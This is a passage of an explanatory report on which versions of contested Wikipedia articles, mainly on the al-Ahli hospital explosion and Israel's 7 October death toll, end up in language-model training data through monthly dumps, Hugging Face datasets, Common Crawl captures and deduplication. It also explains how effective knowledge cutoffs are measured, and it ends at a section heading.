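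### Monthly dumps since January 2026

On 12 January 2026, Wikimedia decided to publish its dumps only once a month (Wikimedia Phabricator, *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps*, 2026). The run due on 20 January did not start. One user complained that the change had broken their workflow without warning, and an engineer agreed that Wikimedia should have announced it first.

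The change halves the chance that a short-lived wording enters any dump. But a wording that does get in stays in the newest official dump for about a month, whereas under the old schedule the next dump began 9 to 19 days later.

Wikimedia also introduced MediaWiki Content File Exports to replace the XML dumps. By August 2026 its download page listed the exports first and marked the XML dumps as deprecated, meaning they still exist but users should move to the new files. The exports also contain wikitext and metadata in XML, so looking up a revision works in much the same way. Engineers generate the exports from a separate table of revision history, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* (2025), so the timing that Carlini and colleagues observed in 2022 may not apply to them.

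The deprecation is narrower than the download page suggests. An engineer explained in the discussion of the January decision that it covers the files containing all pages, whether with current text or full history. Wikimedia had no plan to remove the "articles" file, which has no direct equivalent among the new exports. Developers who want only article text can keep using that file, but those who also want talk pages, as the makers of the Common Pile did, should switch to the new exports. In August 2026, NVIDIA's documentation for Curator, a program that downloads XML dumps and converts them to plain text for training, still gave the old schedule of dumps around the 1st and the 20th.

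### From the dump to the dataset

Many developers download a cleaned dataset from Hugging Face, which hosts models and data, instead of handling a dump themselves. One of the best known is wikimedia/wikipedia. Its English part, which Wikimedia labels 20231101.en, has 6.4 million articles from the dump of 1 November 2023. Other languages, including Arabic, come from dumps of the same date. The dataset last changed in January 2024, but people still use it. Its counter showed about 241,000 downloads in May 2026, according to funkartive's list *datasets* (2024).

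A model that gets its Wikipedia text only from this dataset is trained on articles as they stood in the fourth week of the Gaza war. Its al-Ahli article is the version that stood 15 days after the explosion, with none of the later corrections.

Each article in the dataset has four fields, which Hugging Face lists as the page number, web address, title and text. There is no revision number and no date. A researcher can still recover the revision in three steps:

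1. Take the page number and find the article's public history.
2. List the last revision saved before 1 November 2023 and every revision saved during the run, which took about a day.
3. Clean each of these in the same way as the dataset and see which one matches its text.

If the article did not change during the run, there is only one candidate revision. If it did, two candidates may look identical after cleaning because they differed only in parts that the cleaning removed. The exact revision number then remains unknown, but a model could not have learned the difference from this dataset.

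Newer datasets make these steps unnecessary. Hugging Face's *FineWiki* covers 325 languages and was built from August 2025 copies of Wikipedia's rendered web pages. It keeps the revision number and the time of the last edit for every article. Its sample entry, an article on a Soviet tank corps, has a revision from July 2023 because nobody had edited the article between then and when the copy was made.

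Wikimedia Enterprise's *Wikipedia Structured Contents Dataset on Hugging Face* describes another dataset with revision numbers, made in May 2026 from the English and French Wikipedias. Wikimedia Enterprise sells access to Wikipedia data, so it has a commercial reason to stress what other datasets lose, but the losses are easy to confirm from those datasets' documentation and code.

| Dataset | Date of the copy | Revision number | Infoboxes | References | Tables |
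|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wikimedia/wikipedia | 1 November 2023 | No | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| FineWiki | August 2025 | Yes | In a separate field | Mostly removed | Kept |
| Structured Contents | May 2026 | Yes | Kept | Kept | Kept |

*Considerations for Multilingual Wikipedia Research* identifies two main choices in preparing such data: which articles to include and how to clean their text. Cleaning a disputed article's text can change how a reader would understand it.

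An infobox is the summary panel at the side of an article, and in an article about an attack it usually gives the date, the place and the number of dead. Editors may correct the toll in the infobox but not in the body, or the reverse. If cleaning removes the infobox, only the figure in the body remains, even if it is the older one. FineWiki stores the infobox separately from the main text, so a developer who trains only on the text field also loses the infobox.

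FineWiki also filters out all message boxes, including dispute notices and the banners that mark an article as covering a current event. A script by Hugging Face (2023) for converting finished web pages removes them too, along with lists and "citation needed" tags.

The code in Hugging Face's *Update files from the datasets library (from 1.6.0)* deletes footnotes, tables and reference lists, so a source survives only if a sentence in the article names it, as in "The health ministry reported 471 deaths". If the article instead says "The explosion killed 471 people" and names the ministry only in a footnote, cleaning turns an attributed figure into a plain statement of fact. It also removes the publication date of the news report cited in the footnote, which might have shown that the figure came from the first hours after the explosion. Since the dataset has no revision date either, the text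 alone may not show how old the claim is.

Cleaning can also delete part of a sentence. One cleaned article on Hugging Face places the village of Netherwitton "about west north west of Morpeth", with the distance missing. The number was probably inside a template that converts miles to kilometres. A death toll that editors put in a template could disappear the same way.

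## Comparing the frozen versions of disputed articles

Once researchers know which revision a training set holds, they can compare it with earlier and later ones. In a disputed article, the differences may have little to do with new facts. Editors also move evidence up or down the page, change the word used to summarize it, and add or remove the name of whoever made a claim. The training set contains whichever of these choices were in place when the article was copied.

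### The al-Ahli article from 2023 to 2026

The table compares three versions of the English article on the al-Ahli explosion. The first two come from Kiwix, a program for reading Wikipedia offline, and are not the texts in the training dumps. The third is the live article in November 2026.

| | Late October 2023 | January 2024 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death toll | Nearly the same range as in January | 471 (health ministry), about 200 (diocese), 100 to 300 (US) | The same three figures in the introduction |
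| The "500" | The ministry's figure, later revised | The ministry's first estimate, later revised, though a passage further down questions this | A mistranslation |
| Judgement on the cause | "Most experts" favour a rocket from Gaza, with a caveat | A "consensus" favours a rocket from Gaza, though not conclusively | Contested, with investigations on both sides |

The death tolls in a model's training data would be almost the same whichever of these versions it included, but the explanation of what caused the explosion would be quite different.

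The introduction to the January copy of *Al-Ahli Arab Hospital explosion* reports a "consensus" of independent studies that an errant rocket from Gaza was the most probable cause. It names the Associated Press (AP), CNN, The Economist, The Guardian and the Wall Street Journal. The 2026 introduction names the same five, but only for what they concluded "in the days after the incident". It adds that Le Monde and The New York Times rejected the best-known video evidence for the rocket and considered the cause uncertain. It also lists Al Jazeera, Earshot and Forensic Architecture as investigators who contested the Israeli account.

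Little of this evidence was new. Al Jazeera, Forensic Architecture, The New York Times and Le Monde had all published findings by 3 November 2023, and the January copy already included all four in its body, much further down the page than the "consensus". The main later additions are Forensic Architecture's two reports from 2024. The judgement therefore changed more because editors gave old evidence a more prominent place than because of anything investigators found after January.

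The newest wording is not clearly the best. "Consensus" was too strong even in January, given the dissenting studies further down the same page. The 2026 introduction lists investigators on each side but omits which way most of them lean. The oldest of the three wordings, "most experts" with a caveat, is probably the closest to the assessment by Airwars, which treats the cause as contested but notes which way most investigators lean.

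The January copy also describes the rocket as "currently considered the likeliest explanation". An editor can delete "currently" from the live page when it stops being true, but the word stays in a training set. If the dataset has no revision date, nothing next to the sentence shows that it dates from the winter of 2023–24.

The word "consensus" was still in the introduction when someone quoted it on the article's talk page, *Talk:Al-Ahli Arab Hospital explosion*, in a thread that seems to date from after 9 March 2024. If the word was there the whole time, at least the dumps of 1 February, 20 February and 1 March include it. The quotation differs from the January copy only in the name of the war, which had changed from "2023 Israel–Hamas war" to "Israel–Hamas war". By November 2026 it was "Gaza war". Names like these can help date a copy that has lost its revision number.

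### What the autumn 2023 dumps could contain

The article in each Wikimedia dump could cite only investigations that had been published by then. CNN and the Wall Street Journal published theirs on 21 October 2023, the day after the first dump began and probably too late for it. The version in that dump could hardly have cited a group of news investigations favouring the rocket explanation, because most of them had not been published yet.

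The dump of 1 November could include those investigations, as well as The New York Times's challenge to the Al Jazeera clip and a similar one from The Washington Post on 26 October. CNN disowned the clip in a follow-up on 2 November, so the article in the dump can give only CNN's original findings, if it mentions them. It also cannot contain anything from the Human Rights Watch report of 26 November, which the January copy cites repeatedly. The January copy is therefore a poor substitute for the dump, although they are only about two months apart. The exact wording can be found by page number in the wikimedia/wikipedia dataset, which comes from the 1 November dump.

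Comparing two copies shows that a wording changed between them but not when. Finding that out requires the full revision history. If the wording changed only once, a researcher can find the change among 4,000 revisions in about 12 steps by checking whether the middle revision has the wording, discarding the half that cannot contain the change, and repeating. If editors removed and restored the wording several times, this search finds only one of the changes, so a program that checks every revision is safer for a page with a history of edit wars.

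### Claims that lost their attribution

According to the casualties passage in the January copy, the ministry revised its toll to 471 from an "initial estimate of 500". Much further down, the article includes David Zweig's explanation that the 500 included the injured. Training on this copy exposes a model to both accounts, but a reader who stops early misses Zweig's.

By November 2026, Zweig's explanation that the media's figure was a mistranslation had moved to the introduction, where it was stated as fact without his name. The casualties passage no longer described any revision by the ministry. The footnotes still cite Zweig, but cleaning training data often removes footnotes. Since nobody has proved the mistranslation, the 2026 text replaces one overconfident sentence with another. It would be safer to write that news outlets reported 500 deaths and attributed the number to the ministry,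 and that Zweig doubts the ministry ever gave it as a death toll.

The description of the Al Jazeera clip changed in a similar way. In January, editors attributed each interpretation of the clip to the newspaper or organisation that had made it. The 2026 article states as fact that the missile was Israeli and came from near Nahal Oz. The Israeli military denies this, so it would still be useful to name the source of the claim.

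The later text is still better on this subject. The January copy opens its section on the projectile's path with the Wall Street Journal's and AP's original accounts of a rocket that failed in the air. AP had stopped using the clip as evidence in November. The section doesn't mention the newspapers that ruled it out until several paragraphs later, so a model that learned mainly from the opening would learn a superseded claim.

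Editors also changed background details that affect how plausible the casualty figures look. The January copy gives an estimate of 400 to 500 displaced people sheltering in the hospital grounds, far fewer than the 813 casualties (471 dead and 342 injured) in the ministry's count. The 2026 article cites a clergyman from the diocese for a figure of about 1,000 displaced people in the grounds and another 600 patients and staff inside. The larger crowd makes the ministry's count arithmetically possible, though it is still unverified. A model asked whether 471 deaths were plausible might answer differently depending on which crowd estimate it had learned.

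The examples of earlier incidents changed too. The January copy mentions a history of Palestinian rockets falling short inside Gaza. The 2026 article keeps this and adds the fighting of August 2022, when Israel blamed Islamic Jihad rockets for three explosions that had killed children and later accepted responsibility for one of them. Both are relevant, and a reader who sees only the first is likely to find the Israeli account of al-Ahli more convincing than one who sees both.

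### Checking a sentence against its source

According to the January introduction, Human Rights Watch found that the evidence made an Israeli airstrike "highly unlikely", but the organisation used those words about "a large air-dropped bomb" of the kind Israel had used extensively in Gaza. "Airstrike" is a broader term because it also covers small missiles fired from drones or helicopters.

That difference matters because a small missile is the main kind of Israeli strike that the crater doesn't rule out. According to the January copy, specialists consulted by Le Monde thought the explosion could fit some Israeli missiles, which are usually launched from helicopters or drones.

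Human Rights Watch also considered smaller weapons. It found that the marks around the crater lacked the regular pattern left by warheads with ready-made fragments, such as those on some of the Hellfire and Spike missiles that Israel often uses. It saw signs of Israeli aircraft over the sea to the west at the time, but no evidence that they had launched the munition. These findings count against an Israeli missile. But the sound recorded just before the explosion was consistent with either a rocket or a missile, and the organisation did not describe every kind of airstrike as "highly unlikely".

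Further down, the January copy also goes beyond the source by saying the organisation concluded that a misfired Palestinian rocket had caused the explosion. The subheading of Human Rights Watch's *Gaza*, "Evidence Points to Misfired Rocket but Full Investigation Needed", gives some basis for this. But the text beneath it is more cautious, and an accurate summary would keep its word "apparent" and leave open who launched the rocket.

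The sentence about the airstrike was still in the introduction in November 2026, almost three years after the report came out. It was not the only mistake to last that long:

- Both introductions credit the estimate of about 200 dead to the Anglican diocese instead of its American supporters, although the body of the January copy has the right source.
- Both versions give 314 injured in the infobox and 342 in the text, and credit both numbers to the health ministry.
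- Both introductions have US intelligence pointing to a failed Islamic Jihad rocket, with no mention of how sure the agencies were. The January copy quotes an intelligence official who told NBC News that they had only low confidence that Islamic Jihad had launched it.

None of these mistakes set off a visible dispute over the judgement on the cause, which may be why they lasted. Training on the newest revision would not have avoided them. To find them, someone would have had to check the sources, or at least compare the introduction with the rest of the article.

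Cleaning may accidentally remove one of the conflicting figures. If it drops the infobox, the 314 disappears, and so does the contradiction. In the 2026 article, this would also remove a useful figure, the al-Shifa director's estimate of about 250 deaths, which is in the infobox but not the introduction.

### Israel's death toll for 7 October

Outdated claims can also enter training data without the confusion or conflict seen in the al-Ahli article. Israel's death toll for the 7 October attack is a simpler case and probably a more important one. The official figure was about 1,400 in October 2023, and JURIST's *Blast at Gaza hospital kills hundreds* (2023), last updated on 18 October, cites the prime minister's office for it. Israel lowered the toll to about 1,200 in November, and Human Rights Watch used the new figure on 26 November, attributing it to the Israeli authorities.

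The old figure of 1,400, since superseded, was therefore still the official one when the 20 October and 1 November dumps began. A conscientious editor who checked an article against the latest Israeli statement on 1 November would have left 1,400 in place, and the dump would have copied it without anyone having to restore the figure or time an edit.

The 1,400 figure had an identifiable official source and stood for at least two weeks, unlike the "500" at al-Ahli, which the health ministry's own count replaced within a day. That period included two dump dates, so the dumps will contain the figure wherever an article used it.

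The attack also comes up in far more articles than the hospital explosion does. The toll may appear in articles on the war, Hamas, Israeli politics and the towns that were attacked, and each needs its own correction. Anyone using the 1 November dataset can search it for "1,400" and read the sentences around each match. A sentence like "The attack killed 1,400 people" is out of date. Some matches will be about something else, and others may still be accurate because they report what Israel said at the time, as in "On 1 November, Israel put the death toll at 1,400."

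An editor who replaces one number with the other but keeps the surrounding words can misstate who died and when. JURIST wrote of 1,400 "Israelis" killed during hostilities since the attack, whereas Human Rights Watch wrote of 1,200 "people" killed in the attack itself.

Gaza's death toll became outdated in a more ordinary way, because the war continued and not because the source withdrew its earlier count. JURIST reported 2,778 Palestinians killed, citing the Palestinian health ministry. By 23 November, the figure from local authorities was 14,800, according to Human Rights Watch. Such a total can stay in an article indefinitely if it is dated, but without the date a model may present the toll from the first ten days as the toll of the war.

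### A disputed title and a locked page

On 8 June 2024 Israeli forces rescued four hostages from the Nuseirat refugee camp in central Gaza. The Hamas-run health ministry said more than 200 Palestinians were killed during the operation. In one week, 103 users made 627 edits to the Wikipedia article about it, an average of one every 16 minutes.

Much of the argument was about the title. For a time it was "Nuseirat rescue and massacre", which The Jewish Chronicle criticised for describing a successful rescue as a massacre. The newspaper also objected that the ministry's figures do not separate civilians from fighters. It cited an investigation by the Jewish Journal, which found that a large majority of what it called anti-Israel editors had insisted that a neutral title needed the word "massacre". The critics thought the word passed judgement on the operation, while the editors who wanted it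 thought the title would be one-sided without it.

The rate of editing is a poor guide to which title a dump would have frozen here, because most edits to a busy article add a source or fix a sentence, and the title can stay the same through hundreds of revisions. The next dump was due on 20 June, 12 days after the raid, so wording from the first evening would appear in it only if it lasted until then or was restored by then.

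A title also influences training text more than an ordinary phrase does, because other articles may repeat it when they link to the page and editors often include it in the first sentence. A full-history dump has only the latest title, so researchers have to check Wikipedia's log of page moves to find out what an article was called on a particular day.

The "Gaza genocide" article was locked against editing in October 2025. The lock was due to last until 4 November, and a dump was due on 1 November. If the dump ran on time and no administrator had changed the introduction, it contains the wording that Jimmy Wales was about to criticise, which presented the genocide as fact.

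If the page had been unlocked, its introduction might have been different that day. The lock removed most of that uncertainty, although nobody had chosen this version as the one to preserve.

### Other language editions

Each language edition of Wikipedia has its own articles and editors, and the English edition's special rules for the conflict do not apply to the others. In spring 2024, someone on the English talk page about al-Ahli quoted the "consensus" and asked why the Arabic article was "wildly different".

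Some differences were in coverage. On 29 March 2024, a reader without an account pointed out that the English article lacked many official reactions found elsewhere. The French article included reactions from the Arab League, the African Union, the European Union and the United Nations. The Arabic article included reactions from 16 governments, most of them absent from the English text. Another editor invited the reader to submit an edit request with specific changes. Missing reactions affect which governments a model associates with the event, and they are easy to overlook when comparing death tolls.

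Titles and labels can also differ. Airwars keeps a translated copy of the Arabic Wikipedia article *Al-Bakri family massacre* (2023), about another event that week. Its title uses the Arabic word *majzara*, "massacre", and its infobox places the event within the "Gaza Genocide" and "Operation Al-Aqsa Flood", Hamas's name for its 7 October attack. The English al-Ahli article has "explosion" in its title and in January 2024 placed the event within the "2023 Israel–Hamas war". The two articles show how much of a viewpoint a title and infobox can convey, but they cover different events, so they cannot show how the two editions would describe the same one.

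The date on that Arabic copy is also misleading. Airwars lists the copy under 19 October 2023, one day after the event. But the infobox mentions an Israeli invasion of the Gaza Strip lasting from "2023–present", and the full ground invasion began only on 27 October. The text must be later than the listed date, which may be when someone created the article. Arabic editors may have added the "Gaza Genocide" label months afterwards, although the listed date suggests they were already filing events under it less than two weeks into the war.

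Comparisons between languages need texts from the same day, because otherwise a difference in date may look like a difference in viewpoint. The wikimedia/wikipedia dataset provides the English, Arabic and Hebrew articles as of 1 November 2023. For the al-Ahli hospital explosion, the passages to compare first are the title, the opening paragraph and any sentence that names who was responsible. A model trained on several languages may answer the same question differently depending on the language of the question.

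## Finding older copies in web crawls and reading a stated cutoff

A dump holds one revision of each article, but developers usually also train on web crawls, and some crawled pages contain older versions of the same articles. A researcher therefore has to search the crawls too to find out which versions could have been in a model's training data. The older copies also help explain why the output of a model with a stated 2023 cutoff may best match Wikipedia as it was in 2019.

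### How Common Crawl gathers pages

Common Crawl says its main crawler, CCBot, fetches about three billion pages in each crawl. CCBot finds addresses through links on public pages and through sitemaps, the lists of pages that websites publish for crawlers. It can't fetch everything, so it takes a sample from each domain. Sebastian Nagel, a Common Crawl engineer, told Stegrell (*Mixture of questions*, 2023) that the sample's size depends on the domain's harmonic centrality, a measure of how few links separate it from the rest of the web. The score is the sum of one divided by the length of the shortest chain of links from each other domain. A domain with two others one link away and four others two links away scores 2 + 4 × ½ = 4.

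Common Crawl includes many pages from heavily linked sites such as Wikipedia, but any one article may be missing from a given crawl. The Mozilla Foundation (2024) warns that Common Crawl contains neither the entire web nor a representative sample of it.

Common Crawl's crawler often returns to pages it already has. Nagel estimated, in a reply to Kim (2023), *Question about the process of crawling*, that revisits made up about 60% of recent captures (a capture is one saved copy of one page). The crawler waits longer before returning to a page that has not changed since its last visit, but it keeps every capture it makes. It also recognises only exact duplicates. If an editor changes one digit in an article between two crawls, and both crawls reach the page, Common Crawl will hold both versions.

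Common Crawl made five main crawls in 2023. One ran from 21 September to 5 October, according to *September/October 2023 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Common Crawl, 2023). The next ran from 28 November to 12 December, according to *November/December 2023 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Nioche and Nagel, 2023). The 7 October attack and the 17 October explosion at al-Ahli both fell in the 54-day gap between these crawls.

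The main crawls therefore can't contain a copy of Wikipedia's al-Ahli page from its first six weeks. By the time crawling resumed, the main corrections of October and November had already appeared. The dumps of 20 October and 1 November are a better source for Wikipedia's earlier wording.

### The separate news crawl

Common Crawl has run a separate news crawl since 2016 because its main crawl runs too rarely to keep up with developing events. The news crawler finds articles through news feeds and sitemaps, and its files are released daily, according to Common Crawl's *News Dataset Available* (2016). Nagel told Liu (2021), in *Time of Crawling vs Time of Posting*, that it checks the busiest feeds every 90 minutes and the quietest as rarely as every 90 days. It skips articles more than 30 days old if the feed gives correct dates.

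A check every 90 minutes is frequent enough to catch some of the first headlines about al-Ahli. The New York Times kept "Israeli Strike" in its main headline for roughly two hours, so a crawler checking the feed of an outlet that took about as long to change its headline would probably have captured at least one early version. But the crawler is not guaranteed to capture any particular article, and it may not revisit an article after it has been corrected.

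Lazzaroni, Lasser and Solovev made this crawl searchable in *Infini-News* (2026). They extracted the text of 1.36 billion articles from August 2016 to April 2026 and built an index that finds an exact phrase in a few thousandths of a second. They kept duplicates, so a researcher can see how widely outlets republished a claim such as "at least 500 people were killed". But a phrase that appears twice in one article counts twice, and the dates show when articles were captured, as the University of Graz's *A queryable corpus of (almost) all the news in the world* (2026) explains.

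The collection peaked at 18.1 million articles in November 2022 and began shrinking in 2023, just before the war. Lazzaroni and colleagues suggest this may be because publishers began to block the crawler. About 37% of the articles are in English and about 2% are in Arabic.

News sites also make up roughly 2–3% of the main crawls, according to Nagel in the discussion *Journalistic web sources in CC*. Those pages can be much older than the crawl because the main crawler has no 30-day limit.

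### Looking up the captures of one address

Each main crawl has its own index of addresses, which anyone can search for free. To find out whether a crawl holds a Wikipedia article, and in which version:

1. Choose the crawl on Common Crawl's *Index Server*. CC-MAIN-2023-50, for example, is the one from November and December 2023.
2. Enter the article's full web address. If editors have renamed the article, search for the old addresses too.
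3. Note the time of each capture, and look in the article's public history for the last revision saved before it.
4. Fetch the stored page and compare its text with that revision.

Common Crawl's *CDXJ Index* gives an example using one of the organisation's own pages. A search of the October 2025 crawl finds two captures, made two days apart, one under an address with "www" and the other without. Each line of the index also gives the file that holds the capture, its starting point in that file and its length, so a researcher can download only the relevant 12,695 bytes of a very large file.

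The index also gives a digest, a fingerprint like the one in the dumps, but of the whole captured page. Two captures can therefore have different digests even if nobody edited the article, because a new menu or banner also changes the digest.

Until March 2025, Common Crawl cut off each capture at one mebibyte (about a million bytes). The web page of a long article with hundreds of footnotes can be larger than that, so captures from before then may be missing the end of the article.

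An empty result shows only that this crawl did not capture this address. The article's text may still be in the crawl, on another website.

### Why early wording outlives the article

Many websites that republish Wikipedia articles, known as mirrors, never update their copies. Forum posts also preserve old text, because someone who quotes an article's introduction in an argument has little reason to edit the quotation when the introduction changes. The same happens with news reports, as in the forum post that preserved Al Jazeera's uncorrected story about Jimmy Wales.

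First-day news stories are probably the largest source of superseded claims about al-Ahli. A publisher may add a note or change a headline without rewriting the rest, as PBS did when it left the toll of 500 in the body of its story. Many publishers never update a story. The gap in the main crawls did not keep out the first evening's claims, because a crawler that reached a 17 October story in December saved whatever the publisher had left online.

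Websites that block crawlers can make this worse. A site can block Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, by adding two lines to its robots.txt file, according to Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions*. If the outlet that published a correction blocks CCBot and the sites that repeated the original claim do not, the crawl will contain the claim without the correction.

*Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) notes that Common Crawl has removed New York Times articles from recent crawls and stopped collecting them. Those crawls therefore lack the newspaper's analysis of the Al Jazeera clip, but they may still include retellings of it, such as Middle East Eye's mistaken one.

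To find such copies, a researcher has to search the text of the pages. Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, a collection of English web pages from Common Crawl, is useful for this because it keeps each page's address and capture date and is available one crawl at a time. Searching for an unusual phrase from a known version, such as "currently considered the likeliest explanation" from the January 2024 al-Ahli article, should turn up copies of that version on any site.

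### How "Dated Data" measured effective cutoffs

Cheng and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University introduced the idea of an effective cutoff and a way to estimate one without seeing the training data. They took about 5,000 of the most edited articles on the English Wikipedia and collected a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023, which gave them 85 dated versions of the set.

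They then measured each model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of every version, which for most articles covers little more than the introduction. For each month they discarded the highest and lowest 2.5% of the results and averaged the rest. Finally, they rescaled the monthly averages so that a model's lowest became 0 and its highest became 1:

relative perplexity = (month's average − lowest average) ÷ (highest average − lowest average)

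If the average perplexities for three months are 12, 10 and 11, their relative perplexities are 1, 0 and 0.5. The month at 0 is the effective cutoff, because the model predicts Wikipedia's text from that month best. The low point was often broad, so Cheng and colleagues advise reading the result as a spread of dates.

To check the method, they also tested models on 500 New York Times articles from each month between January 2016 and July 2020. As expected, articles from early 2020 onward were harder to predict for models whose web data ended that year.

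To explain the Wikipedia results, the group searched nearly four trillion tokens of open training data for copies of the same articles. They compared each likely match with all the monthly versions by edit distance, the number of single-character edits needed to turn one text into another. Changing "500" to "471" takes three edits, or 0.15% of the length of a 2,000-character text. They counted a text as a copy if its distance from any monthly version was under 20%, and assigned it to the month of the closest version.

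| Models | Wikipedia text chosen by the developers | Latest crawl used | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, GPT-Neo, GPT-J | Dump of March 2020, included three times | 2020 | March 2020 |
| RedPajama | Dump of March 2023 | January 2023 | Mid-2019 |
| OLMo | Dump of March 2023 | June 2023 | Early 2020 |
| Falcon-RW | None | February 2023 | January 2020 |

RedPajama, a set of models built to reproduce Meta's LLaMA with open data, shows the clearest mismatch. Its developers included a March 2023 Wikipedia dump in the training data, yet RedPajama matched versions of the articles from almost four years earlier. More than 80% of the Wikipedia texts found in its training data were versions from before 2023.

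Cheng and colleagues tested Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters and LLaMA models with up to 65 billion, and within each family the best match stayed at the same date whatever the model's size. A hundred articles were enough to reproduce the result for the full set, but with 50 the curves became unreliable. The method therefore describes a model's Wikipedia text as a whole and can't show which version of a single article the model learned.

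### Old pages and missed duplicates

Cheng and colleagues traced the early dates to two causes. One is that new crawls contain many old pages. A 2023 crawl contains Wikipedia text going back to 2016, much of it on sites that copied an article once and never updated the copy.

Falcon-RW was trained on RefinedWeb, a collection that left out every page on wikipedia.org so that developers could add a clean copy of Wikipedia themselves. The model still matched Wikipedia as it stood in January 2020, because RefinedWeb included copies of the articles from other websites.

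The other cause is that deduplication, the removal of repeated texts from a training set, misses many copies. RefinedWeb contained two versions of the article on the Qing dynasty that differed only in their footnote numbers. C4, made from a single 2019 crawl, contained two copies of the Natalie Portman article that differed only in spacing, although its makers had tried to remove any run of three sentences that occurred more than once. The web portion of RedPajama contained one text about Adam Sandler ten times. The dump usually supplied each article once, so older copies could easily outnumber the dump's version.

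Pythia's developers trained one set of models on the Pile, a collection of 22 datasets, and another on a deduplicated version. The Pile includes the March 2020 Wikipedia dump three times by design, and the models trained on it match that month sharply. Deduplication removed the extra copies. The models trained on the deduplicated version have no sharp match, and their best match is earlier, closer to the dates of the old Wikipedia copies in the Pile's web pages.

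Deduplication changed the rest of the Pile too, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of deduplicating Wikipedia. But it suggests that cleaning can make a model's knowledge older when it removes copies of a good version that were added on purpose and misses accidental copies of worse ones.

Hugging Face used a more tolerant method for FineWeb. Its program breaks each page into overlapping sequences of five words and estimates how similar two pages are from the sequences they share. Call this similarity s, the number of sequences found in both pages divided by the number found in either. The program compares 14 groups of eight hashes, short numbers calculated from the sequences, and treats the pages as duplicates if all eight match in at least one group. The probability of this is

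P = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

If an editor changes a death toll near the middle of a 100-word text, the old and new versions each have 96 five-word sequences, 91 of which are the same in both. That makes s = 91 ÷ 101, or about 0.9, and P over 99.9%, so the program will almost certainly treat the two versions as duplicates and keep only one. Since it compares words and not dates, it may keep the one with the old toll.

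If the text doubles in length instead, s falls to about 0.5 and P to about 5%, so both versions will usually survive. An article on a breaking event can grow that much within days. This kind of deduplication is therefore good at removing copies that differ in a single fact but poor at removing the short first draft of an article that later grew long.

FineWeb also applies the test only within each crawl. Hugging Face had planned to deduplicate the whole collection at once, but its trial models did better when it deduplicated each crawl separately. An old news page in both the November/December 2023 crawl and the next one can therefore appear twice. The November/December 2023 crawl is one of three that Hugging Face recommends for smaller training runs.

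### Newer models and the current year

The mismatch persists in later models. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, repeated the perplexity method on five models whose training data runs to December 2023. Two OLMo 2 models from the Allen Institute for AI matched Wikipedia from autumn 2018. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B matched May 2019, and its Llama 3.2 1B matched November 2020.

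The group mainly wanted to find each model's implied current year. They gave models the start of a sentence, such as "In 2021 there", and checked whether the next word was more likely to be in the past tense ("was", "were") or in the present or future ("is", "are", "will"). The implied current year is the first year for which the present and future forms are more likely. For 13 models tested before any chat training, this year differed from the end of the training data by 0.85 years on average, compared with 2.71 years for the perplexity dates.

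The two methods estimate different things, so this result does not show that the perplexity method is simply worse. Verb tense gives a good estimate of when the training data ends, but Cheng and colleagues designed their method to find which version of a source a model knows best. If most of a model's Wikipedia text is from 2019, then 2019 is the right answer for Wikipedia, even if the rest of the data is more recent. The monthly versions also stop in April 2023, so the method could not have returned December 2023 for any of the newer models.

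The individual dates may still be unreliable. The two Llama 3.2 models have the same stated cutoff, but their estimated dates are 18 months apart. Van Adrichem and colleagues list March 2020 for three deduplicated Pythia models, whereas Cheng and colleagues found an earlier date. But the studies agree that models trained mostly on web crawls tend to match a version of Wikipedia several years older than their newest data.

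Asking a model for the date is less informative. Before chat training, the OLMo 2 models gave scattered answers when asked directly for the current year, averaging between 2011 and 2016. After chat training, they consistently gave 2023, the most common year in the chat training data. Putting a date in a model's instructions also changed its direct answers 94.6% of the time but its verb tenses only 1.7% of the time. A chatbot that correctly gives today's date, or its own stated cutoff, may still have learned from much older text.

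An article that began on 17 October 2023 has no copies from 2019, so the bias towards old versions would show up as too many copies from its first months. The bias can affect articles on Hamas or the Gaza Strip more, because copies from years before the war are still on the web. A model may learn mainly the pre-war version of such an article, even if its training data also includes a great deal about the war.

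### Four positions for the cutoff

A stated cutoff is still useful because it limits which corrections a model can have seen, but developers don't all mean the same thing by it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) lists two dates for the model, the end of its training data and a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date through which its knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". Both are June 2026. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives Claude Haiku 4.5 a reliable date of February 2025, although that model's training data runs to July 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a single knowledge cutoff, 30 April 2026.

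The gap between the two Haiku dates is understandable because people go on writing about an event for months or years. When a developer collects the data, the last few months before the cutoff are thinly covered, mostly by early reporting.

If a model's training cutoff comes before an event, its training data contains no early wording about that event. Claude Opus 3's training data ends in August 2023, two months before the attack and the hospital explosion. Without a search, the model has no access to the early death tolls or the corrected ones. It may still produce a number when asked, but a wrong number would be fabricated rather than outdated.

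If a model's training data ends after a claim is published but before it is corrected, the model sees only the old version. For Israel's toll of 1,400, that period lasted from October into November 2023. For the claim of 500 deaths at al-Ahli, it lasted less than a day, so hardly any training set would end within it.

A model can also be in this position for one source only, for example if a developer combines the Wikipedia dataset of 1 November 2023 with news stories from 2024. The web text may instead end before the stated cutoff. A developer could state a cutoff of 31 October 2023, but if the web pages all came from Common Crawl's main crawls, none would be later than 5 October, so they would not mention the attack.

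OLMo 2, Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.2 have training cutoffs of December 2023, soon after the 7 October toll was corrected, but this doesn't guarantee that they will give the new figure. Their training data probably includes both figures, but most of the coverage of the attack by then dated from October, when the official number was still 1,400.

Claude Haiku 4.5 is in a similar position with the Israeli strike that hit al-Ahli in April 2025. The strike came after the model's reliable cutoff but before the end of its training data, so that data may cover the strike mostly through first reports.

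GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 have cutoffs about two and a half years after the corrections of late 2023, so later articles, reports and books have had time to use the corrected figures. A late cutoff helps less with a contested claim, because there is no correction for later sources to adopt. The training data includes more of the later wording, such as the newer introduction to the al-Ahli article, but older copies still contain the earlier wording.

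### How the mix of texts changes

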